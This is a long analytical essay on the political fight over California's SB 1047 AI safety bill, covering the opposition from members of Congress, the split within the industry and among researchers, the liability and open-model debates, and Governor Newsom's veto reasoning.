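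AB 2930, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was an obvious choice for a Democrat who put present harms first. It would have made companies assess their automated decision tools for discrimination. Wiener pointed it out to Lofgren on 11 August. Eight days later, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Speaker Rivas, urging him to stop SB 1047. They did not mention AB 2930, which failed at the end of the month, or discrimination, which Lofgren had raised with Wiener. Their examples of present misuse were scams and nonconsensual pornography. They said they would support a more targeted approach to real harm but did not name a bill that took that approach.

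### Would AI companies have left California?

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release their models in California. She cited Meta, which had recently held back some of its AI models from Europe because of the rules there. In a separate statement, Khanna said the bill would punish entrepreneurs without dealing with the real problems of AI, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

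A company could not have avoided the bill's duties by leaving California, because they applied to companies that did business there. Wiener said people had wrongly predicted an exodus before, for instance when the state passed its data privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who thought reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden would not drive Silicon Valley away.

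The Meta example supports only the second half of Lofgren's warning. A company could have escaped the bill by giving up its Californian customers, but that would have meant leaving what Wiener called the fifth largest economy in the world. More plausibly, it might have delayed a model, or released it to paying customers without publishing the weights. Either would have hurt Californian startups, though less than losing the industry.

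Khanna's complaint about entrepreneurs doesn't fit the final bill well, because its cost thresholds would have exempted almost any startup. Lofgren and Eshoo accepted that few companies would have to comply, but they worried that this handful of large companies might capture the regulator and use the rules to protect themselves. They suggested helping small companies meet the same requirements as large ones. That might have made capture less likely, but it would also have given small companies the duties Khanna feared.

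### State law or federal law

In her first letter, Lofgren mentioned her committee's jurisdiction to explain why she was writing, and asked the legislature to study the subject further. She did not say that California should leave AI to Congress. By 19 August, she and Eshoo were arguing openly that states should sometimes defer to the federal government and that SB 1047 was such a case. They wrote that the United States was competing with China and that only the federal government could negotiate AI rules with other countries.

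Wiener answered that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi told the nine that if they disliked state rules, they should write federal ones, which could displace California's.

The federal government had made little progress on regulating AI. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". But KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the Science Committee had recently advanced nine bills, all with an uncertain future, and that no committee had approved anything with the scope of SB 1047.

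SB 1047 also would not have prevented Congress from acting, since federal law would have taken precedence over it. The need for international agreements is a good argument for an eventual federal law, but a weaker one against California requiring safety tests in the meantime.

Lofgren and Eshoo also said that they had often defended California's laws from federal preemption, including its privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution. So they accepted state regulation in principle, even of technology companies, but they wanted federal control of this subject and thought this bill was bad. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, also wanted Congress to set the rules for AI. Republicans held the House in 2024, so Democrats who agreed with him could not have passed such rules alone.

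### Committee seats and technology districts

Democrats whose work in Congress involved AI were more likely to oppose the bill. Nine California Democrats sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee or the AI task force, and five of them opposed it. Only four of the other 31 opposed it, including Lofgren, the top Democrat on the Science Committee.

Jurisdiction may have mattered because these members had heard more testimony about AI than most. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the Science Committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 in which the risks of AI were a major focus. The members may also have wanted to keep control of a subject in their jurisdiction, or Lofgren may have asked colleagues she already worked with to sign. But Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, and Sara Jacobs, another member, did not sign the letter despite their experience with AI.

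Democrats representing the centre of the industry were much more likely to oppose the bill. All four members for San Francisco, Palo Alto, Santa Clara and San Jose opposed it, compared with five of the other 36 California Democrats, or 14%. Kevin Mullin, whose district lay between San Francisco and Palo Alto, was not one of the opponents. Opponents from San Diego, Orange County, Los Angeles and the Sacramento suburbs had less to lose locally if AI companies moved, although they may still have cared about the state's economy and tax revenue.

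Pelosi, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented many people whose jobs depended on technology companies. They may have opposed the bill for those constituents' sake and also believed it was bad. But Wiener represented many of the same people, so having such constituents did not force a politician to side with the industry.

### Contact with industry, and money

Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that their staff "constantly communicate" about the risks of AI with academics, civil society groups, companies of all sizes, open-source developers, venture capitalists and federal agencies. The two members based their conclusion on SB 1047 largely on advice from the Science Committee's Democratic staff, who regularly consulted industry and others. Both industry and its critics could therefore reach these members.

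KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* says that proponents of AI had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill the bill, but it doesn't describe a meeting or a request. Gandhi wrote that the nine repeated industry's talking points, "intentional or unintentional". Their arguments did overlap with industry's, especially on open models, but people who share an opinion often use the same arguments. Unlike an ordinary trade association, Lofgren and Eshoo also praised the whistleblower protections and public reporting, and warned about the dominance of large AI companies.

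Lofgren's opposition was also useful to business, because CalChamber needed Democratic votes and she was a senior Democrat. Two days after she wrote to Wiener, CalChamber was quoting her letter in its campaign against the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* reports that Lofgren also personally urged state lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote. This is good evidence that she lobbied against SB 1047, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked her to.

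Donations are a poor explanation for the group as a whole. Eshoo and Cárdenas were leaving the House and had no further congressional campaigns to pay for. Ron Conway, a technology investor who fought the bill, had supported Newsom and Wiener, so help from a technology donor did not reliably turn a Democrat against regulation. Even if the nine had received more technology money than the other 31, this would not prove much, since people who work in the industry often give to the members who represent them. None of the accounts of the nine describes a member changing position after a donor's request.

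In August, Wiener dropped the new state office and the perjury charges from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvements but still wanted the bill defeated because they rejected its basic design. Their reaction is consistent with a sincere belief that nobody could yet test reliably for catastrophic risk, but people who wanted to defeat the bill for other reasons would have reacted the same way.

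### The rivalry over Pelosi's seat

Pelosi had a possible motive that the other eight lacked. In 2024 many people expected Wiener to run for her seat when she retired, perhaps against her daughter Christine. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* says that Pelosi's intervention "was widely seen" as an attempt to undercut Wiener, but it does not name anyone who had discussed this with her.

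Pelosi denied this motive on KQED's radio programme Forum on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, she said that those who reported it didn't know what they were talking about, and that her concern "has nothing to do with elections". She repeated that the bill was well-intentioned but ill-informed.

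Pelosi would be expected to deny the story whether or not it was true, so the timing of her opposition is more informative. Lofgren had opposed the bill nine days before Pelosi did, and eight members of Congress had asked for a veto one day before her statement. None of them had a daughter who might run against Wiener. Pelosi joined a campaign led by colleagues she had worked with for decades, and she represented the city where OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters, so she had enough reasons to oppose the bill without any rivalry.

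London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, also raised concerns about the bill, although she was not trying to keep Wiener out of Congress, which makes the personal explanation even less necessary. KQED describes her as a longtime ally of Wiener, yet she wrote an open letter asking for more work with industry, government and community groups before the state adopted a law that might add "unnecessary bureaucracy". Breed did have her own reasons to avoid a quarrel with technology companies, as she was running for re-election that autumn.

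Wiener and Christine Pelosi never ran against each other for the House seat. In 2025 Wiener announced his campaign for it two weeks before Nancy Pelosi announced her retirement, and Christine Pelosi ran for his state Senate seat instead, according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution. This does not show what Nancy Pelosi expected in August 2024. She could have disliked the bill on its merits and still been glad of a chance to criticise her daughter's likely opponent. At most, the rivalry might explain why she published her own statement when eight colleagues had already argued against the bill.

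## Was the technology industry united against the safety advocates?

Most of the companies, investors and trade associations that took a position on SB 1047 opposed it, but the industry was not united. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, thought the final bill would probably do more good than harm. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed it. At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. The bill also had many supporters who were not AI safety campaigners, including actors, trade unions and a national women's organisation.

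### The companies and investors that opposed the bill

Meta publicly objected to the bill in June 2024. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also thought the bill made unrealistic demands of companies that release open models. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a Politico newsletter, reported that Meta had never before spoken out on state AI regulation and that some of the largest technology companies had spent most of the session working behind the scenes.

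OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after he had agreed to the main amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and belonged with federal agencies (OpenAI (2024)). He wrote that if states hired their own experts, they would compete with the federal government for the few people who understood these risks. He also warned that engineers would leave California, and quoted Lofgren in support.

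Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon did not call any of the tests or safeguards unreasonable, though he did object to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for these risks.

Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They would have strengthened the federal AI Safety Institute, widened researchers' access to computing, and funded AI education. As he described them, none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it. If OpenAI objected only to California imposing such duties, one would expect it to have asked Congress to impose them.

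Google also opposed the bill, according to a San Francisco Standard count quoted in Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Microsoft told KQED that it had no position but would have preferred a federal law.

Investors opposed the bill mainly on behalf of start-ups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, wrote a letter that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The National Venture Capital Association also asked the Assembly to reject the bill, noting that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised money since 2020 (NVCA, 2024).

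Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had interests beyond start-ups. Both owned part of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, and OpenAI was one of the few companies likely to have to comply with the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did TechNet, an association of technology executives, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that describes itself as centre-left. Chamber of Progress, the free-market think tank R Street Institute and six other groups asked for a veto in a letter published by R Street, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They complained that parts of the bill were stricter than the European Union's AI Act and that the legislature had cut CalCompute back to a feasibility study.

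Some opponents appealed to Newsom as fellow Democrats, and their opposition was part of an argument about what the party should stand for. Vivian Shen, who ran two start-ups, signed an *Open Letter* asking him for a veto and added, "As a lifelong Democrat, I also hope that Democrats stay pro-business".

### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July, Anthropic's head of state and local policy, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He said Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if the legislature made every change in his letter (Anthropic (2024)).

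Dempsey objected mainly to penalties before any harm had occurred. The July text required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and the state could have sued a company for large sums over inadequate tests, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Dempsey doubted that state officials who had never built a frontier model would know which precautions worked.

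He proposed a system based on deterrence. Each company would publish a safety protocol and decide for itself what to put in it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act against a company that had no protocol, ignored or lied about the one it had, or had a model that posed an imminent danger. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability for the damage if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

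Suppose a company tests its model carelessly, and a criminal later uses the model to shut down a power grid. The July bill would have let the attorney general sue over the careless tests before the attack. Under Anthropic's plan, if the company had followed its own weak protocol and described it honestly, the state could not have sued until the attack happened, unless it could show that the danger was imminent.

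Dempsey thought deterrence would appeal to people who doubted the risks, because they could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against dangers they did not believe in. But other people would also be in danger, and a company that wrongly dismissed the risk might not be able to pay for thousands of deaths. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore deter it less than the size of the harm would justify.

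### What the August amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The final text gave Anthropic some of what it had asked for.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Removed it |
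| Let courts consider a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Did so, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or dishonest protocols and imminent dangers | Limited the largest penalties to actual harm and imminent threats, but still allowed court orders over other violations |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Set the minimum at $10 million |
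| Drop the duty to identify large customers of computing clusters | Kept it |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Protect only employees, and only when they report problems with the protocol | Kept wider protection, including for contractors |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. He also told KQED that he made the changes because California had a large budget deficit and they gave the bill a better chance with legislators and Newsom. Removing a new state office would have saved money regardless of Anthropic's views.

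Other critics influenced the text too. The July bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Wiener had said that this applied only to copies in the developer's possession, but Andreessen Horowitz argued in a legal analysis sent to him on 2 August that the text applied this limit only to modified versions, not to the original model. The final bill limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, of both original and modified models.

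### Anthropic's guarded verdict

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day OpenAI declared its opposition. He described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain of this (Anthropic (2024)) and did not ask Newsom to sign it.

Amodei pointed out that several AI companies had published safety policies but some had none, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results. He saw this as a practical reason to favour SB 1047, which would have required every large developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, while leaving the details to the company.

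He worried about the audits. Auditors would have had to judge whether a company had complied with the whole bill, including its vague duty to take reasonable care, under binding rules set by the Government Operations Agency. He thought a sensible agency could make this work, but a clumsy one might distract auditors from the dangers that mattered. He also feared that the attorney general could overuse court orders before any harm had occurred.

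Amodei blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he said had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process. He wrote that it would greatly damage the field if people came to associate preventing AI catastrophes with badly designed rules.

Fortune and the bill's sponsors described this letter differently. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill. The sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance". Fortune's description is more accurate, since the sponsors left out Amodei's uncertainty. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, it complained of "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, a harsher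 criticism than any Amodei had made to Newsom about the final text.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the federal government was, in principle, the better regulator of national security risks. Anthropic's Amodei thought AI might enable serious misuse within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI's Kwon pointed to progress in Congress and the White House. The companies therefore disagreed mainly about what California should do if the federal government didn't regulate frontier models.

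Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had safety policies like the one the bill required, so complying would have cost them less than a rival that had none. This may also have given Anthropic a commercial reason to accept the bill, but it does not explain why Anthropic accepted it when OpenAI and Google opposed it.

### Employees and Elon Musk

On 9 September, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a statement in favour of the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). Their statement contradicted Meta's claim that the required tests did not exist, or at least its conclusion that companies could not be expected to do them.

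Tech.co counted 113 signatories and Axios about 120. They included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI. Of the 113, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 risked more by signing than people who had already left.

Employees also signed the letter asking for a veto. Its list of 228 names, a few of which appear twice, includes three people at Meta, one at Google and one at OpenAI. The lists show that some people with detailed knowledge of frontier models thought their own employers were wrong. They are not a fair poll of the companies' staff, because the supporters set out to recruit AI company employees while the opponents invited anyone to sign, and both groups of employees were a tiny share of the workforce.

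Whistleblower protections gave employees a direct interest in the bill. In June, Google and OpenAI workers had warned that existing law protected people who reported crimes but not people who reported dangers no law yet covered. An Assembly committee recommended stronger protection soon afterwards, and Wiener expanded that part of the bill, according to The Markup (2024). Vox had also revealed that departing OpenAI staff would lose valuable shares unless they promised not to criticise the company, a condition OpenAI later dropped.

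Musk called his endorsement a "tough call", but said that California should regulate AI as it would any technology that might endanger the public. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, signed the employees' statement. xAI was building large models, so it would probably have had to comply with the bill itself. Musk might also have welcomed rules that burdened OpenAI, his competitor, though nothing he said about the bill suggests this.

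Dan Hendrycks belonged to both of the supposedly opposing sides. He was Musk's safety adviser at xAI, an AI company, and a leading safety advocate whose organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was linked to one of the bill's sponsors.

### Who should be liable when someone misuses a model?

Opponents compared AI models to ordinary tools. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The three organisations, which develop or distribute open-source software, thought it equally unreasonable to expect the developer of a general-purpose model to control what its users do.

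Anthropic's July letter contains the best reply. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court should not blame the manufacturer, because a laptop cannot detect what its owner is planning. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic argued that developers should therefore investigate how people might use their models to cause a catastrophe and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

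Opponents also disagreed with Wiener about whether the bill created new liability. In an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024) wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that SB 1047 was narrower than existing law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered that contracts between software companies and their customers often prevent claims for purely financial losses.

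Both points can be true, because they concern different victims. A business that loses money after a model gives it bad advice may have signed away its right to sue, but someone injured in a cyberattack on a hospital has usually signed no contract with the developer. SB 1047 was mainly about the second kind of victim, so the contract argument does little to show that developers were safe from such claims before the bill.

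But Wiener understated how much the bill added. He wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a company neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Three weeks later, Anthropic objected that the text allowed large penalties even if no harm had occurred. The August amendments made Wiener's description more accurate, although the attorney general could still go to court before a catastrophe. The bill also created detailed duties, audits and a public official with the resources to enforce them, none of which existed under ordinary negligence law.

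Y Combinator inaccurately claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener correctly replied that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime.

Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the argument. It said executives would have to swear to uncertain estimates of how dangerous a model was, and cautious lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could imagine, making the statements long and uninformative. The August amendments greatly weakened this objection by removing the perjury penalty.

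Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, raised a problem that the amendments did not solve. In his comment on the veto letter, he predicted that companies would copy one another's safety practices, because following common practice would make them hard to accuse of carelessness, while a new and better method might look risky in court. Amodei instead expected companies to invest in safety research, because a better protocol would help them defend themselves. The bill told courts to consider both a protocol's quality and what rivals did, so either could have happened.

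### Would start-ups have had to comply?

Wiener repeatedly said the bill did not cover start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, partly because some AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a model, not to the money a company had raised. A start-up could raise $300 million, spend $40 million training a model and have no duties under the bill.

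The firm also wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model. The three models had used that much computing in their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26, so exceeding the lower number did not show that the bill would already cover them.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, a gap the final bill largely closed with a $10 million minimum. The firm was also right that companies were using about four times as much computing each year, so more models would soon pass 10^26 operations. But the $100 million condition would still have exempted companies that trained their models for less.

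Start-ups that depended on larger companies' models could also have suffered indirectly if those companies stopped releasing them. This was a much stronger objection than the claim that start-ups would have to comply with the bill themselves.

### The strongest argument about open models

Others shared Lofgren's fear that liability would discourage companies from publishing model weights. Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator's headquarters that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

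The best argument for the objection is that nobody can test a model perfectly, and a company can't recall weights it has published. If a company that keeps its weights private discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can add a filter or withdraw access. An open developer can do neither, so it would face more legal risk than a closed developer that had run the same tests, and might stop publishing even harmless models.

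Outsiders can study an open model without its developer's permission, and Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, warned that losing open models would harm AI safety research. Without them, start-ups would also have become more dependent on a few large companies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made similar arguments, but they welcomed CalCompute and offered to help improve the bill instead of asking the legislature to reject it.

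The supporters' best answer is that the extra legal risk reflects an extra danger. If an open model can help someone make a pathogen, its developer cannot undo the release, so it should be more careful beforehand. Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. He is a Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, an organisation that promotes free sharing of creative work, and he thought the bill would make open models safer and therefore more attractive to the people who build on them.

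The immediate effect would also have been small. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, so start-ups could have kept using their existing open models. The bill would have affected only later, larger models, and mainly Meta's, since few other companies could afford to train such a model and give it away.

The strength of this objection, like that of Lofgren's version, depended on how dangerous those later models would be and whether developers could make safeguards that survived fine-tuning, and nobody knew either in 2024.

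Andreessen Horowitz weakened its case by arguing both that the bill burdened interstate trade so heavily that it was unconstitutional and that developers could avoid it by leaving California. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but if a company could escape the law by moving to Texas, the law would burden business outside California much less.

### Researchers disagreed with one another

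Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. So did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had long warned about losing control of advanced AI. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, although he signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University. Ng ran an investment firm that helps start AI companies. Their jobs gave them an interest in the outcome, but they also gave reasons that someone without such an interest could accept. Ng told KQED that the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the "hypothetical risks" of the technology. He preferred rules against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography.

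Industry ties do not separate the two groups well. Hinton and Li held different views, though both had worked at Google. Hinton was there for years before he left and began to warn about AI, and LAist describes Li as a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud.

Academic researchers were also split. Russell's Berkeley colleagues Ion Stoica, Matei Zaharia and Gonzalez were the first three names on the veto letter. Surya Ganguli of Stanford also signed and asked Newsom to regulate uses of AI instead of frightening people who release open models. But the bill's sponsors listed more than 70 academic researchers among their supporters.

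Opponents sometimes treated support for the bill as the work of a single movement. Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporting organisations as "EA just doing EA things", according to an earlier Fortune article (2024). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely associated with the movement, had funded the Center for AI Safety. Tan's description fit some of the bill's early supporters, but not the unions and other groups that joined later.

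### Unions, women and parents

SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, asked Newsom to sign the bill. Its members had an interest in AI because companies could use it to copy their faces and voices, but SB 1047 did not address that. The National Organization for Women also supported the bill. According to the sponsors, the Service Employees International Union, the California Federation of Labor Unions and more than 180 artists did too.

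ParentsTogether Action (2024), a campaign group for families, told Newsom that parents were always "playing catch up" with new threats to their children, including social media. The group wanted the state to act before AI caused similar problems.

These groups suggest that people could take both catastrophic and present harms seriously. SAG-AFTRA supported both SB 1047 and protection against digital copies of performers. Its members could distrust technology companies for what they were already doing and conclude that the state should also regulate what they might do next. Ng was concerned about deepfakes but drew the opposite conclusion, so concern about present harms did not by itself determine a person's position on the bill.

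A few technology companies joined this coalition. The sponsors listed Imbue and Magic, which develop AI models, and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Their support shows that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator did not speak for every start-up.

### Lobbying the legislature

California's lobbying disclosures do not show how much anyone spent on SB 1047. Organisations that employ lobbyists report their total spending each quarter and list the bills they tried to influence, but they do not have to say how much they spent on each. A large company's total for the summer of 2024 would also include its lobbying on other AI bills, privacy, taxes and other issues, so dividing it by the number of bills would not give a meaningful figure for SB 1047.

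Meta wrote to Newsom's staff and leading legislators about the bill. The National Venture Capital Association and Anthropic wrote to Wicks before her committee considered it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent copies of their letter to Wicks, two other Democratic committee chairs and a consultant to the Assembly's Republicans. Geek News Central (2024) quotes another appeal against the bill, which argued that California was in deficit and relied on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI start-ups to other states could hurt its budget. Y Combinator wrote separately to Wiener and two people on important committees.

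The venture capitalists did not persuade Wicks, who voted for the bill. The clearest result of industry's effort before the Assembly vote was the August amendments, but they satisfied few of the companies that had complained. Anthropic, which had withheld its support, cautiously approved of the amended bill. OpenAI announced its opposition after the changes, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill the next day.

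Supporters also organised. The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signed a petition. By then the legislature had passed the bill, and both sides were trying to persuade the governor.

### How well does "safety advocates against industry" fit?

Each row in this table is one case. The explanation fits a case if people or organisations in the industry opposed the bill, or if people who had already campaigned on or warned about catastrophic AI risk supported it.

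| Who | Type | Position | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI developer | Opposed | Yes |
| Meta | AI developer | Opposed | Yes |
| Google | AI developer | Opposed | Yes |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Cautiously favourable | No |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI company owner | Supported | No |
| Microsoft | Technology company | No position | No |
| Imbue, Magic and Notion | Start-ups | Supported | No |
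| Andreessen Horowitz | Investor | Opposed | Yes |
| Y Combinator | Investor | Opposed | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Trade association | Opposed | Yes |
| TechNet | Trade association | Opposed | Yes |
| Chamber of Progress | Trade association | Opposed | Yes |
| The 113 or more signatories | Current and former AI company employees | Supported | No |
| The three sponsors | Campaign groups | Supported | Yes |
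| Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Researchers | Supported | Yes |
| LeCun and Ng | Researchers with industry jobs | Opposed | Yes |
| Li, Ganguli and others | University researchers | Opposed | No |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Open-source organisations | Wanted major changes | No |
| SAG-AFTRA and other unions | Unions | Supported | No |
| National Organization for Women | Women's organisation | Supported | No |

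Describing the split as safety advocates against industry misplaces nine of the 20 cases in the table. The number falls to seven if supporting this bill is enough to make the unions and the National Organization for Women safety advocates. The share would also be smaller if the table listed every trade association that asked for a veto. But the five frontier developers, whose models the bill was most likely to cover, were divided. Three opposed it, one supported it through its owner, and one thought it was probably worth having.

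## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline. He wrote that the bill targeted the wrong models, ignored how people used them and lacked an empirical basis. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe. He did not mention the objection he had stressed in public twelve days earlier.

### The argument in the veto message

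In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) argued roughly as follows:

1. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and has a responsibility to regulate them.
2. A law can select models by their cost and computing power, or by the risks they actually pose.
3. SB 1047 covers only the largest and most expensive models, but smaller, specialised ones may prove equally dangerous or worse.
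4. The bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", and it might also hold back useful innovation.
5. It ignores whether people use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applies strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.
6. Regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI's abilities are heading, and this bill does not.

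Newsom also conceded that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols were necessary and that bad actors should face severe penalties. He disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve or that the state had no role in addressing national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

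On these points Newsom agreed with Wiener and disagreed with other opponents of the bill. Lofgren considered the catastrophic risks largely hypothetical, and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to handle them. If Newsom meant what he wrote, a preference for federal rules is a poor explanation of the veto.

### Does a gap in the law justify having no law?

Newsom was right that the cost of training a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which can give it many of the large model's abilities for much less money. Such a model could have been dangerous and still fallen below the bill's cost threshold.

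But a distilled model gets its abilities from a larger model, which the bill would often have covered. The larger model's developer would have had to check it for dangerous abilities before releasing it, which would have given some warning about models distilled from it. Newsom's point is stronger for a specialised model, such as one trained only on genetic data, because there may be no larger model behind it to test.

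Even then, the bill's failure to cover small models is a reason to widen it. If a city required smoke alarms only in large blocks of flats, fires in small blocks would be a reason to require alarms there too. To justify a veto, Newsom needed to show either that the bill would make people careless about small models or that its burdens would outweigh its benefits.

Newsom gave no evidence that the bill would make people careless. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that ordinary tort law already requires developers to take care, so developers of small models would still have had a legal reason to do so. His concern that the bill would harm innovation is more serious, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill left out small models, since covering them would have burdened many more companies.

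Newsom also accepted a size threshold in another bill he signed that month. AB 2655, on deceptive election content, applies only to platforms with at least a million users in California. People can spread such content on smaller platforms too, but he did not reject the bill for giving voters a false sense of security.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported SB 1047, argued on thezvi that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed the governor's stated reason. She thought there were reasonable arguments for and against the bill, but she did not consider Newsom's reason one of them, because exempting cheaper models protects start-ups.

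Pelosi's response to the veto makes Newsom's reason look even stranger. She thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). She was praising him for protecting small developers, though he had just complained that the bill did not regulate small models.

### Could the state regulate uses instead?

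Newsom's point about settings is clearest for ordinary business uses. A small model that helps run an electricity grid can do more damage than a large one that answers questions about lost parcels, so a law could require tests from the grid operator but not the parcel company.

Regulating how AI is used works if the user is a business that the state can inspect and fine, but much less well if the user is a terrorist who wants help making a pathogen. Astral Codex Ten gave the hypothetical example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning a model that Meta had published. A law on uses would then apply to al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply. Such a law would also do little about a model that causes damage while acting on its own. In both cases, the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm.

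The state can reduce the danger without regulating models, for example by making power and water companies improve their defences. That would help against attackers using any model, including the small ones that worried Newsom. But these defences would not stop someone from making a biological weapon, so they are not a substitute for checking what a model can do.

Newsom was wrong to suggest that SB 1047 put strict standards on basic functions. The bill regulated a model's developer, regardless of how customers used the model. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties as a developer. A developer might have paid for tests on a model that people then used only for harmless tasks, but it could not have known in advance how they would use it.

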